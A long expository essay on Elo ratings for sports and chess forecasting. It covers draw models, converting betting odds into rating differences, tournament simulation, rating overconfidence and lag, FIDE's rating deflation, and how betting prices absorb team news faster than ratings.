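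Football researchers have often used the ordered logit. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) credits Hvattum and Arntzen with showing in 2010 that it works well with Elo ratings, and *Fixing Match-Fixing* (2018) uses it as a benchmark for models that predict exact scores. Its weakness is that it uses the same slope for wins and losses, which restricts how the draw probability can change with the rating difference. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* (2026) uses the ordered probit, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, and checks its conclusions with a multinomial logit, which does not require a common slope.

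The baseline model in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) is also a multinomial logit. One of the three outcomes serves as the reference, and each of the other two has an intercept, a slope for the Elo difference and an adjustment for neutral venues, which makes six coefficients to estimate. They are easy to estimate from thousands of international matches, but one season of a small league may have too few matches to estimate them reliably.

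A more basic criticism of Davidson's model is that it sets the ratio of two players' strengths equal to the ratio of their wins against each other, however many games they draw. A player with 2 wins, 1 loss and 97 draws against an opponent would count as twice as strong, as would a player with 200 wins and 100 losses. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) argues that the draws are relevant evidence about the gap. They surely are in this example, since the player with 97 draws scored 50.5% and the player with none scored 66.7%. The objection matters less in football, where draws are a minority. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (2024) considers both Davidson's model and an older one by Rao and Kupper, and chooses Davidson's.

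In chess, the modelled draw rate has to change with the standard of play. Milvang's formula does this by making the thresholds depend on the players' average rating. For two equal players, it gives a draw rate of 22% at a rating of 1,600 and 49% at 2,400, so a single value of ν for all of chess would be badly wrong for either lower-rated or higher-rated players.

### From a price back to a rating difference

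The same formula, run backwards, turns a probability into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

In the running example, proportional normalisation gave a 53.6% chance of a home win and a 26.1% chance of a draw. The market's expected score is therefore 53.6 + 13.05 = 66.7%, and D is about 120, compared with 80 from the ratings. The teams have equal Elo ratings before home advantage is added, so the odds imply that the home team is 40 points stronger. The power method would have given an expected score of 67.3% and a D of about 125, so how the overround is removed explains little of the gap.

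Expressing the disagreement in rating points makes it comparable across matches. A difference of 5 percentage points corresponds to many more rating points when the favourite has a 94% chance than when the teams are even. In FIDE's table for converting scores to rating differences, going from 50% to 51% adds 7 points, while going from 98% to 99% adds 88. A score of 100% has no finite rating difference, so FIDE enters a notional 800. Rating differences calculated from very short odds are therefore unreliable, because a small error in removing the bookmaker's margin can change them by dozens of points.

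### Series and tournaments

In a best-of-seven series, the first side to win four games goes through. If a team wins each game with probability p, independently of the others, and q = 1 − p, its chance of winning the series is:

p⁴ × (1 + 4q + 10q² + 20q³)

The four terms cover series in which the team loses zero, one, two or three games. The result is 60.8% when p is 55% and 71.0% when p is 60%. A long series favours the better team and magnifies any error in the single-game probability.

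With home advantage, p changes from game to game. An easy way to calculate the series probability is to pretend that the teams always play all seven games, which does not affect who gets to four wins first. Suppose two equal teams each win 60% of their home games, and one of them has four of the seven games at home. That team wins at least four games, and therefore the series, 53.2% of the time.

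The chance of winning a small knock-out tournament can also be worked out by hand. Suppose that, on neutral ground, a team rated 1,800 plays one rated 1,600 in one semi-final, and a team rated 1,750 plays one rated 1,700 in the other. The 1,800 team reaches the final with probability 76.0%. Its opponent there is the 1,750 team with probability 57.1%, and it beats that team with probability 57.1%. Otherwise it plays the 1,700 team, which it beats with probability 64.0%. Its chance of winning the tournament is therefore 0.760 × (0.571 × 0.571 + 0.429 × 0.640), or about 46%.

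Larger tournaments, with groups and tie-breaks, need simulation. The computer draws a random result for each match from that match's probabilities and applies the competition's rules to decide who advances, until the final has been played. After 10,000 runs, the share of runs a team wins is its estimated chance of winning the tournament. The random error in that estimate is about 0.4 percentage points for a team with a true chance of 20%. For a team with a 0.2% chance, the error is about a fifth of the estimate, so longshots need more runs.

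If a knock-out match can go to penalties and the shoot-out is close to a coin toss, the expected score is a reasonable probability of advancing, because it counts a draw as half a win. Group matches need separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. An overrated team is overrated in every round, so a better simulation draws each team's true strength from a plausible range at the start of each run and keeps it for the whole tournament. Inferring team strengths from odds on the tournament winner takes more effort.

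### Why the formula can be overconfident

Favourites in chess have long scored less than their ratings predict. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared ratings with results in 1.54 million FIDE-rated games played between October 2007 and August 2010. Players with a 240-point advantage should have scored 80%, but they scored about 76%, as if the advantage had been 200 points, or about 0.83 times its actual size. The same ratio held throughout the data. After Sonas multiplied every rating difference by 0.83, the logistic curve matched the results very well. This is equivalent to replacing the 400 in the formula with 480.

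The problem then got worse. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, found that over the previous five years, players with a 200-point lead had scored 68% instead of the expected 76%, so their lead was worth only about 130 points. He attributed this mostly to the formula for newcomers' first ratings, which rated many of them too low. These newcomers took points from established opponents, who then became underrated and took points from others. As a result, ratings at the bottom of the list drifted down, away from those at the top.

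FIDE responded in March 2024 by raising the ratings of players below 2,000, by up to 400 points for those near 1,000. According to Chess.com's *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players*, the change affected about 350,000 people. Anyone who had fitted a scale to earlier chess results had to refit it.

Some overconfidence would remain even in a well-run system, because a rating is an estimate. Players at the top of a list are there partly because they are strong and partly because they have been lucky, so the true gap between two players tends to be smaller than the rating gap. Uncertainty about the gap also pulls the best forecast towards 50%. Szczecinski turns this into a correction. If v is the variance of the errors in the ratings and V is the variance of the true strengths, the scale should be multiplied by:

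β = a × √(1 + 2v / (a × (1.6s)²)), where a = 1 + v/V

Here s is the Elo scale for powers of e instead of 10, so 400 becomes 174. Once ratings have settled, v is about sK/2. A larger K makes ratings respond faster but also makes them noisier, so they need a larger correction.

He tested this on a simulated league of 30 players with fixed strengths. The best-fitting β was 1.13 with a K of 20 and 1.45 with a K of 60, so the usual 400 should have been about 450 and 580 respectively. The correction left the log loss at 0.59 with a K of 20 and reduced it from 0.62 to 0.60 with a K of 60.

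A second simulation included draws, at a rate of about 25% between equals. The Elo updates ignored home advantage, although the simulated results included it. The average log loss was:

| How the ratings became probabilities | K = 20 | K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Elo's implicit draw model | 1.118 | 1.161 |
| Draw rate from past results | 0.999 | 1.026 |
| Draw rate and home advantage from past results | 0.990 | 1.017 |
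| The same, with a refitted scale | 0.989 | 1.004 |
| All parameters fitted together | 0.987 | 1.003 |
| True strengths known | 0.976 | 0.976 |

Szczecinski shows that with draws scored as half a point, the Elo update is exactly the maximum-likelihood step for Davidson's model with ν = 2, in which equal sides draw half their matches. The forecasts in the first row use this model, and they did worse than giving each outcome a one-third chance, which scores 1.099. Most of the improvement came from using a realistic draw rate. Refitting the scale helped noticeably only when K was large.

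Real data can require stretching rating differences rather than shrinking them. Szczecinski applied the same methods to 5,719 men's internationals from 2018 to 2024, fitting the parameters on one period and testing them on a later one. A realistic draw rate and home advantage reduced the log loss from 0.998 to 0.894. Refitting the scale stretched the rating differences by about 45% and reduced the log loss further to 0.893. FIFA's ratings had moved too slowly to spread far enough apart, so the formula gave favourites too low a chance of winning.

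Fitting the scale to results is safer than copying a correction from another sport. The forecaster can regress results on the rating difference before each match, using a logistic regression, or an ordered logit if there are draws, with a separate term for home advantage. If the fitted slope is 0.83 times what the Elo formula assumes, the 400 in the formula becomes about 480. The forecaster should then check the fit on later matches.

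Home advantage needs its own term because it isn't subject to the same errors as the ratings. In Szczecinski's first simulation, its effect on the forecast barely changed while the effect of a rating point shrank by almost a third. The 80 points in the running example are all home advantage, so a correction for noisy ratings would hardly change the 61.3%. With a K of 20, his formula implies that the error in the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 59 points, so the 40-point disagreement with the market is fairly small by comparison.

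### When one number per side is not enough

Elo assumes that a single number describes each side against every opponent and in all conditions, and refitting the scale cannot correct that assumption. Tennis Abstract's *Why Do My Forecasts (Sometimes) Sharply Differ From Betting Markets?* (2025) reports that the site's Elo forecasts always favoured Rafael Nadal at the French Open, but never by as much as bettors did, and that the bettors were right. The slow clay in Paris suited him, but the ratings combined his results there with those on faster clay, such as Madrid's. The forecasts also probably underestimated Jannik Sinner indoors, because they treat indoor and outdoor hard courts as the same surface.

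Separate ratings for each surface are a partial solution, but each rating is then based on fewer matches. Young players sometimes enter Wimbledon qualifying without having played a professional match on grass. Even an overall rating can be based on very little data. At a minor tournament in Chile in 2025, Tennis Abstract's forecast favoured Milledge Cossu, ranked in the 1600s, over Alafia Ayeni, ranked 731. Cossu had no record at that level, and his starting rating was higher than Ayeni's, because Ayeni had a poor recent record there. The betting market made Ayeni a heavy favourite, and he won in 68 minutes.

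Styles of play can also produce results that no ranking can reproduce. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. If all three play each other equally often, their ratings settle at about the same level, and Elo forecasts 50% for every match. If A plays mostly against B, A's rating rises above B's and probably above C's, in which case Elo favours A over C, even though C usually wins. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that ratings in such cases depend on who plays whom. Each schedule still has a single set of ratings at which the expected changes are zero.

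In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis and Go, and rejected it on all eight. This does not prove that styles matter, because they also found that players' skills change over time, which the basic model does not allow. They compared Elo's forecasts with those of two more flexible systems. One gives each player several numbers, which allows for cycles like the one above, and the other uses the two players' head-to-head record.

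On tennis, Elo had a log loss of 0.624, compared with 0.637 for the system that gives each player several numbers, 0.682 for the head-to-head record and 0.693 for a coin toss. Most pairs of players have met too rarely for their head-to-head record to be very useful. Elo or a closely related system also came first on chess, Go and four of the other five sets. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, with only 27 competitors and more than 4,600 games for each, where both flexible systems did slightly better. Few sports have so many games between so few competitors, so a single well-fitted rating is usually the better starting point, with adjustments for surface or venue where there are enough results to estimate them.

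## Calculating how far a rating lags

When a team becomes stronger or weaker, its Elo rating takes many matches to catch up. The number of matches depends mostly on K, and a forecaster can work it out with a pocket calculator.

### Time constant and half-life

Suppose a team's rating is G points too high, and the team plays an accurately rated opponent of about its own level. Near 50%, the Elo curve has a slope of 1/(4s), where s = 400/ln 10, or about 174. An error of G points therefore makes the team's expected score too high by G/(4s), or G/695. On average the team scores that much less than the formula predicts, so its rating drops:

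average drop per match = K × G/(4s)

With a K of 20, each match closes 20/695 of the gap, or 2.9%. The next match closes 2.9% of what is left, and so on. After n matches the average remaining gap is:

G × (1 − K/(4s))^n ≈ G × e^(−nK/(4s))

The time constant is the number of matches that close about 63% of the gap, and the half-life is the number that close half of it:

time constant = 4s/K ≈ 695/K

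half-life = ln 2 × 4s/K ≈ 482/K

Closing 90% of the gap takes 1,600/K matches. The table compares these numbers with the length of a regular season in the NFL (17 games), a 20-team football league (38 matches) and the NBA, the North American basketball league (82 games).

| K | Time constant | Half-life | Gap left after 17 | Gap left after 38 | Gap left after 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 matches | 48 matches | 78% | 58% | 30% |
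| 14 | 50 | 34 | 71% | 46% | 19% |
| 20 | 35 | 24 | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| 32 | 22 | 15 | 45% | 17% | 2% |
| 40 | 17 | 12 | 36% | 11% | 1% |

FIDE uses K values of 10, 20 and 40 for chess, and Wunderlich and Memmert fitted a K of 14 to European club football results. With a K of 14, a football team whose strength changes in August still has almost half of the resulting rating error in May. An NFL team plays so few games that even a K of 40 leaves over a third of the error at the end of the regular season.

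Treating the rating as a weighted average of past performances also shows the lag. With a K of 20, the latest match has 2.9% of the weight, and the last 24 matches together have half. The other half belongs to earlier matches, when the team may have had a different manager and different players.

Szczecinski uses the same time constant, taken from a 2024 analysis by Gomes de Pinho Zanco and colleagues. He checked it by running his simulated league of 30 players 200 times, with K set at 60 in one version and varying at random between 10, 20 and 30 in the other. The average ratings followed the formula reasonably well in both, so when K varies from match to match, the formula can use its average. His rule of thumb is to trust a new rating after two or three time constants. At a K of 20, that means 70 to 104 matches, or roughly two to three seasons of league football.

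A rating adjusts more slowly when matches are lopsided, because the Elo curve is flatter away from 50%. If a team is always 200 points stronger than its opponents, the half-life at a K of 20 rises from 24 matches to 33. If it is always 400 points stronger, the half-life is 73. A dominant club in a weak league can decline for a long time before its rating falls much, because it still wins most of its matches.

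Opponents' ratings also change. In a closed league, the winner gains the points the loser drops, so the total never changes. If one of 20 teams becomes 100 points weaker, its rating eventually drops by about 95 points and the other 19 each gain about 5. This produces the correct 100-point change in the difference between that team and each of the others, and forecasts use only the differences.

### A team that loses its best player

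Suppose the home team in the running example has just lost a player worth 100 points for the rest of the season. Its rating is still 1,700, but its true strength is now 1,600, so its true expected score in this match is 47.1%, not 61.3%.

If the same fixture takes place five matches later, a K of 20 will have corrected very little:

100 × (1 − 0.0288)^5 = 86

The home team's rating will have dropped by only 14 points on average, to about 1,686. With Davidson's model for draws, the forecasts are:

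| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo before the loss | 48.7% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 61.3% |
| Elo five matches later | 46.8% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 59.4% |
| True probabilities | 34.2% | 25.9% | 39.9% | 47.1% |

The rating still makes the home team a clear favourite even though the away team is more likely to win. An error of this size adds about 0.04 to the log loss per match on average. That is over thirty times the difference between the best and worst ways of removing the overround from Interwetten's odds, so a forecaster who relies on ratings has more to gain from following team news than from choosing the best of those methods.

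A short absence causes a different problem. If the player returns after missing six matches, the rating will have dropped by about 16 points, so the team goes from being overrated to being underrated by that amount. With a half-life of 24 matches, half of the new error will still be there most of a season later.

The example assumes that someone knows the player is worth 100 points. In practice this is a guess, often a poor one. But a forecaster who immediately subtracts only 50 points will still be closer to the truth than the plain rating until about 24 matches have passed.

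### How little one match reveals

It is tempting to solve the problem by raising K. The trouble is that one result contains very little information about strength.

Consider a sport without draws and a side that is 100 points stronger than its opponents, so it wins 64% of its matches. An evenly matched side wins 50%. Over n matches, chance alone gives the winning percentage of an evenly matched side a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For the 14-point difference to be twice as large as that, n has to be:

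n = (2 × 0.5/0.14)² ≈ 51

After about 50 matches, the stronger side would pass this test only about half the time. It would need about 100 matches to pass four times out of five. Draws lower these numbers a little because they make scores less variable. If 26% of matches are drawn, the stronger side would need about 38 matches, a full league season, to pass half the time.

Five matches provide much less evidence. A side with a 50% chance in every match wins at most one of five 19% of the time. A side that has become 100 points weaker than its opponents has a 36% chance in each match, and wins at most one of five 41% of the time. Such a run therefore slightly more than doubles the odds that the side has really declined. If real declines of this size are rare, bad luck is still the more likely explanation.

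The Elo update relies on the same weak evidence. When the weakened team plays an opponent with the same rating, its rating falls by an average of 2.8 points at a K of 20, but any single match moves it up or down by 10 points. Both figures are proportional to K.

### The trade-off between noise and lag

Because of these random movements, a rating never settles on the true strength, even if the strength never changes. The size of the remaining error follows from a balance. Each match between equals adds K²/4 to the variance of the rating, since the variance of a win-or-lose result is 1/4. Each match also closes a fraction K/(4s) of any existing error, which reduces the variance by a fraction of about K/(2s). The two effects cancel when the variance v is:

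v = sK/2

The formula gives a standard deviation of about 42 points at a K of 20 and 72 points at a K of 60. In Szczecinski's simulation, the measured variance was about 1,762 at a K of 20, compared with 1,740 from the formula, and about 5,807 at a K of 60, compared with 5,220. The formula is therefore accurate for ordinary values of K and somewhat low for large ones.

This noise is large compared with many of the rating differences people argue about. In March 2026, neighbouring players in the top 20 of FIDE's list were less than 20 points apart. Those players have a K of 10, and at that K the formula gives a standard deviation of about 42 points for the difference between two ratings, so the list isn't a reliable guide to which of two neighbours is stronger.

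For the team that lost its best player, tripling K to 60 hardly helps. The lag shrinks faster, but the noise grows. The typical error below combines the two, as the square root of the squared lag plus the variance:

| Matches since the loss | Lag, K = 20 | Typical error, K = 20 | Lag, K = 60 | Typical error, K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86 | 96 | 64 | 96 |
| 10 | 75 | 86 | 41 | 83 |
| 20 | 56 | 70 | 16 | 74 |

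The larger K is very slightly better after ten matches but worse again after twenty. It also makes every other team's rating noisier, including those of teams whose strength has not changed.

The best K depends on how much strengths usually change. Suppose a team's true strength moves at random between matches, up or down, with a standard deviation of q points. This adds q² to the variance of the error after every match, and the balance becomes:

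v = sK/2 + 2sq²/K

The first term is noise and grows with K. The second is lag and shrinks with K. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

K = 2q

A K of 20 is therefore best when q is 10. Over a 38-match season, random steps of 10 points add up to a typical change of 10 × √38, or about 62 points. The table gives the typical error in rating points for different values of K and q.

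| K | q = 0 | q = 5 | q = 10 | q = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 42 | 66 | 122 |
| 20 | 42 | 47 | 59 | 93 |
| 40 | 59 | 61 | 66 | 83 |
| 60 | 72 | 73 | 76 | 87 |

Doubling or halving K from its best value increases the typical error by only about 12%, so there is little point in tuning it finely. Even the best K in each column leaves a large error. If strengths change by 10 points between matches, no fixed K can get the typical error below 59 points.

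These formulas are approximations, and they assume that:

- opponents are about equally strong and have accurate ratings
- there are no draws, and home advantage is already in the formula
- K is fixed and small compared with 695
- changes in strength are random, frequent and equally likely in both directions

If 26% of matches are draws, the noise at a K of 20 drops from 42 points to about 36. Lopsided matches leave the noise about the same but increase the lag.

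The last assumption is the least realistic. Much of the change in a football team comes in jumps, such as when the club sells a striker or appoints a manager. A fixed K is a compromise, too small for these jumps and too large for the quieter periods between them. Glicko and similar systems vary the size of the update instead.

Steady improvement is another exception. If a player improves by q points in every game, the gap between strength and rating levels off at q × 4s/K points and remains while the improvement lasts. For a junior chess player who gains 3 points of strength per game, the gap is about 52 points at a K of 40 and 104 at a K of 20.

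### What mathematicians have proved

Mathematicians have recently begun to prove results of this kind without the approximations. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) studied players with fixed strengths whose results follow the Bradley-Terry model, and kept the ratings between a maximum and a minimum. They proved that the average of a player's ratings after the early matches comes close to the player's true strength. The speed at which it does so nearly matches the best guarantees for methods that analyse all the results at once.

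How quickly ratings adjust also depends on the schedule. If two groups of players never meet, no method can compare them, and if they seldom meet, information passes slowly between them. This matters in international football and chess, where most opponents come from the same region.

The same paper shows that Elo ratings are slightly biased even in the long run. Without the caps, however, a player's average predicted score over the whole schedule is exactly right, although errors against strong and weak opponents can still cancel out in that average.

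Cortez and Tossounian (2026) removed the caps in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* and proved that the ratings approach a stable pattern of random variation exponentially fast, as the half-life formula would suggest. In that pattern, the average error is at most a constant times √K when K is small. This agrees with the variance of sK/2, which makes the standard deviation proportional to √K. They also note that a rating with a very large error takes longer to recover, because one match can move it only a limited amount. The half-life formula therefore underestimates the recovery time for errors of many hundreds of points.

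Neither result covers players whose strength changes, which is the case that matters for lag. Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities for Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains*, extended the analysis to them. Once the effect of the starting ratings has worn off, his bound on the average squared error, added up over all players, is:

(Δ + 2η²)/κ

Here η is the step size, equal to K/s, and Δ is a limit on how much the strengths change between matches. The rate of correction κ is proportional to η, so a larger η reduces the part of the bound due to changing strengths and increases the part due to noise. The best η is proportional to √Δ. This is the same trade-off as in the approximation above, but the bound does not confirm the exact rule K = 2q, because Δ includes the size of the changes as well as their squares.

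The proof assumes that players' strengths stay within known limits and change independently of match results, so it does not cover a player who loses confidence after a defeat. It also assumes that enough matches link all the players. A separate result about ratings averaged over a long period allows occasional sudden changes in strength, as long as the average change is small.

Zanetti's bound is far too loose for calculating a lag. If strengths range up to 400 points on either side of the average, κ contains a factor of 1/10,000, and the guaranteed speed is tens of thousands of times slower than the formula's. The theorem shows that Elo ratings follow changing strengths, but the approximation gives a realistic idea of how quickly they do so.

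### FIFA's ranking after six years

FIFA's ranking of men's national teams adjusts slowly. Its scale of 600 gives an s of about 261 and a time constant of about 1,042/K matches. The time constant is 17 matches for late World Cup matches, which have a K of 60, and 208 or 104 matches for friendlies, which have a K of 5 or 10. Twelve friendlies with a K of 5 correct a rating about as much as one World Cup semi-final.

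Szczecinski used 5,719 international matches, starting in June 2018, when the current system began. He divided the number of matches each team had played by the time constant for its average K. By 2020, no team had played enough matches to equal one time constant. By 2024, 80% of teams still had not, and 98% had played fewer than two time constants, the minimum in his rule of thumb. After six years, most ratings therefore still depended partly on the teams' starting ratings.

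Roughly, 5,719 matches among about 210 national teams come to about 54 per team. A team needs an average K of about 19 to complete one time constant in that many matches. Qualifiers have a K of 25, but weaker teams play many friendlies, which have a lower K, and seldom reach the final tournaments, which have a higher one. If a team has an average K of 12, its 54 matches amount to 0.62 time constants and close about 46% of the original gap.

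It makes sense to use a small K for friendlies, because teams often experiment in them and the results are less informative. But K also controls how fast a rating changes, so the rating of a team that plays mostly friendlies hardly moves. The teams that play the fewest important matches also have the least accurate ratings.

Szczecinski stretched the rating differences for his forecasts, which corrects for this lag on average but not for each team. A team that has improved a lot since 2018 can still have the same rating as one that has always been mediocre.

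### Under-rated young players in chess

Chess has the opposite problem, with ratings too far apart, but lag is part of the cause. Sonas distinguishes newcomers who are improving from those whose first rating is too low, who gain points without improving.

His figures for 2010 to 2013 show both errors in first ratings. Players who started between 1,100 and 1,199 gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, scoring about 0.05 per game more than expected. Against evenly matched opponents, this corresponds to a rating about 35 points too low. Players who started above 2,000 lost points on average, so their first ratings were probably too high. The two groups roughly balanced at the time, but this ended after it became easier to get a rating and the most common starting ratings were between 1,000 and 1,199.

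The errors then spread from newcomers to established players. Over the five years before the report, players rated near 1,000 scored 19% against opponents rated near 1,400, although the table predicted 8%. Among players rated between 1,000 and 2,000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating.

Deflation took longest to reach the top players, because they mostly play each other. Every January from 2010, the list had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2,200 or more, even as the total number of players grew enormously. Over the last five years of that period, that number shrank. It seems unlikely that so few of the new players had become that strong, and Sonas takes this as a sign that deflation had reached the top of the list.

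Juniors already have a K of 40, which gives them a half-life of only 12 games. This helps less than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes accurately rated opponents. Suppose a group of juniors play only each other and all become 100 points stronger. If they have equal Ks, whatever one gains, another loses, so their average rating stays the same however high K is, and they are all underrated against outsiders.

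Points do enter the system when a junior with a K of 40 beats an adult with a K of 20, because the junior gains twice what the adult loses. But Sonas notes that juniors mostly play other juniors. He mentions that Chess Scotland gives both players points when two equally rated juniors draw, and says FIDE may eventually need something similar.

FIDE's changes of March 2024 dealt mainly with starting ratings. FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2,000 and increased the minimum rating from 1,000 to 1,400. It also now includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1,800 when calculating a player's first rating. These draws serve as a starting guess, which keeps a few bad results from producing a very low rating. Sonas tested the plan by recalculating the games of 2022 and 2023 as if the ratings had changed in January 2022. In that test, the plan removed about two thirds of the gap between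 favourites' expected and actual scores.

Chess.com's *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players* quotes Milvang's objection that a one-off increase adds no mechanism to prevent the same deflation from returning. Later evidence suggests he had a point. *FIDE rating changes*, an analysis of the October 2024 list, finds teenagers concentrated between 1,400 and 1,500 and describes them as tending to be "extremely underrated". *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, with data from March 2024 to June 2025, reports continuing deflation and large swings caused by juniors.

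A slightly more encouraging analysis by age on Lichess, a chess website, found that young players' ratings rose much more slowly after the reform, which fits with the reform's rating increase having removed part of their lag. Players aged 35 to 49 still lost points slightly, and those over 50 had the steepest decline. Some of that decline may reflect players getting weaker with age, so it doesn't reliably show how underrated their young opponents are.

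ChessBase's *Suggestion for FIDE* proposes a K-factor "holiday", a year in which every player would have a larger K. If K rose from 20 to 40, the half-life would drop from 24 games to 12, and ratings that were badly wrong would improve. But the standard deviation of the noise would rise from 42 points to 59, even for players whose ratings were already accurate. If everyone had the same K, the juniors' extra points would also have to come from their opponents.

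## Why prices usually take in news before ratings do

A price can be ahead of a rating for two reasons. It may reflect facts that the rating never uses, such as an injury, or it may adjust faster to facts that both use, such as a result. Only the second is strictly a difference in speed. Before a match, most of the price's advantage seems to come from the extra facts, because the latest results have been available for days and bettors do not always interpret them well.

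### Facts that are not results

*Using Forecasting to Detect Corruption in International Football* (Reade and Akie, 2013) compares bookmakers' odds on 9,567 international matches with forecasts from a model based on Elo ratings. Both use past results, but bookmakers can also allow for injuries, the weather and the players' state of mind, which a model covering thousands of matches has to leave out.

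A single player can matter a lot in basketball. theScore's *NBA playoff injury woes* reports that the San Antonio Spurs were favoured by 1.5 points in the third game of a play-off series, without Victor Wembanyama, and by 5.5 points in the fourth, with him. If final margins vary around the bookmakers' line with a standard deviation of about 12 points, the Spurs' chance of winning rose from 55% to 68%, which is equivalent to a gain of roughly 90 Elo points. Home advantage doesn't explain the change, because the third and fourth games of a series take place in the same arena. An Elo rating with a K of 20 moves by less than 20 points after any one game, whoever played in it.

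When a club announces an injury, the line often moves by less than the player is worth. As Sauer points out in a study of injured basketball players, bettors partly anticipate many absences. Suppose a star is worth four points and bettors already think there is a 50% chance that he will miss the game. The line already includes two of those points, so the announcement moves it by only two more.

Bettors can know about a piece of news and still misjudge its effect. *COVID-19, Home Advantage in Professional Soccer, and Betting Market Efficiency* (Fischer and Haucap, 2021) cites a study by Bernardo, Ruberti and Verona, which found that odds in the main European football leagues underestimated the benefit of replacing a head coach. Part of that benefit could be luck evening out, since clubs usually sack coaches after bad runs, but the odds still underestimated these teams. An Elo rating makes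 no allowance for a new coach until the results change.

Elo ratings also don't reflect transfers or changes in motivation until they affect results. A club that sells half its team in July will have the same rating in August as it had in May. Motivation can fall near the end of an international qualifying group, when some matches are between teams that can no longer qualify. Some Elo systems give unimportant matches a smaller K, but this reduces how much the result changes the ratings afterwards and doesn't affect the forecast for the match itself.

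### What lies behind a score

A bettor who watched a 1–0 win can discount it if the losers had a player sent off after ten minutes. The basic Elo update is the same as for a 1–0 win in which one side dominated. Bettors' extra information should make prices more accurate, but there is less evidence for this than for the benefit from injury news, and there is some evidence that bettors give recent scores too much weight.

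*Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* (Moskowitz, 2021) examines betting prices in the main North American basketball, American football, baseball and ice hockey leagues. An earlier draft covers 59,592 games, with data up to 2013. Moskowitz measured each team's form over its last one to eight games, using wins, points margins and the returns from betting on the team. Between the opening and closing odds, prices tended to move towards teams in good form. The game results then reversed those moves, which suggests that bettors had overpaid for form.

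The effect was stronger near the start of a season, when there was less evidence about how good each team was. A small K limits how much a team's rating rises after three wins that came from luck rather than real improvement.

### Changes between matches

An Elo rating changes only after a match, and national teams can go months without playing one. Only thirteen countries played more than 100 matches in Reade and Akie's data, which cover about nine years. Bookmakers usually open NFL odds about six days before a game and can change them at any time until it starts. In the NBA, the gap between opening and closing odds may be only a few hours, but teams often announce who is playing during that time.

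Dare, Dennis and Paul (2015), in *Player absence and betting lines in the NBA*, found significant errors in the opening lines for games in which a player was absent. The line then tended to move against the team missing the player, especially if the player was important, and by the close there was no profitable way to bet on the error. Bookmakers may have corrected the line themselves or been forced to by bettors, but a forecaster who uses the price just before the game doesn't need to know which.

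This is the most direct evidence that prices take in player news before a game. It also shows that an opening price, like a rating, cannot reflect an absence that nobody knows about yet.

### Paying people to correct the price

Someone with information that the price doesn't yet reflect can make money by betting, and the bet moves the price. Sharp bookmakers strengthen this effect by watching the customers who usually win. Nobody makes money by correcting an Elo rating, and the formula has no input for a correction.

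Fixed matches are an extreme case. People who know that a result has been arranged can bet on it, and their money raises the implied probability of that result, while the Elo forecast does not change. Reade and Akie therefore treated unusual gaps between bookmakers' and model forecasts as a possible sign of fixing. They were following up a claim by Europol, the EU's police agency, about almost 300 suspicious matches, and found only mild evidence of fixing. Secret information can cause a large gap between odds and ratings, but ordinary team news is a much more common cause.

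The cost of betting limits how accurate this process can make a price. In the running example, the home team's odds are 1.80, so backing it is profitable only if its true chance of winning is above 55.6%. The market-implied probability is 53.6% and could be two percentage points too low without giving anyone a reason to correct it. Moskowitz found that the overpricing of recent form was too small to cover the cost of betting against it, which would explain why it lasted.

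### How quickly prices react to a goal

Goals are a good test of how quickly prices take in news, because everyone watching learns of them at almost the same time. But even a correct price keeps changing after a goal. Suppose the teams would average 1.0 and 0.7 goals over a whole match, and the first team leads 1–0 after 30 minutes. It has a 78% chance of winning. If nobody scores in the next half hour, its chance rises to 84%, because the opponents have less time left to score. Gil and Levitt saw prices drift for 10 to 15 minutes after goals at the 2002 World Cup and concluded that the market was slow, but some of that drift should have happened even if the market had reacted immediately.

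Reade and Croxson, in *Information and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying goals scored just before half-time. No football is played during the break, so a price that has fully absorbed the goal should not move. Across the 53 matches they studied, prices did not drift. This is good evidence against a large delay, although a sample this small could easily miss an error of one or two percentage points that lasts a few minutes.

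Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, found errors of about that size. They studied the first goal in 2,017 matches on the Betfair exchange between 2006 and 2011, leaving out penalties. Their measure of surprise, s, is the other team's chance of winning minus the scoring team's, one minute before the goal. It is positive when the underdog scores. Betfair stops trading for about two minutes after a goal, so they compared the prices two minutes after it with who eventually won. With p as the scoring team's market-implied probability, the best fit was:

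ln(true odds) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + 0.157 − 0.385s

True odds here are the probability of winning divided by the probability of not winning. If two equal teams are playing and the price implies a 65% chance for the team that scores, the formula gives 68.5%, so bettors have underreacted. If a clear underdog scores (s = 0.6) and the price implies a 35% chance, the formula gives 33.3%, so bettors have slightly overreacted. They switch from underreacting to overreacting once s rises above 0.41.

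The errors shrank by about 40% a minute and were mostly gone after five minutes. Bets based on them made 2.8% after commission when placed two minutes after the goal, but only 0.8% when placed after six minutes, which could have been luck. The evidence for overreaction is weaker than for underreaction. When Choi and Hui simply counted wins after very surprising goals, the shortfall was not statistically significant.

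Some live markets have been slower. *The Efficiency of ‘In-Play’ Australian Rules Football Betting Markets* reports that odds offered during matches in the 2009 season underrated the team in the lead, especially if that team was the favourite and playing away. Simple bets on the leaders would have made significant profits. The study covers only one season, and it looked at fixed-odds betting rather than an exchange.

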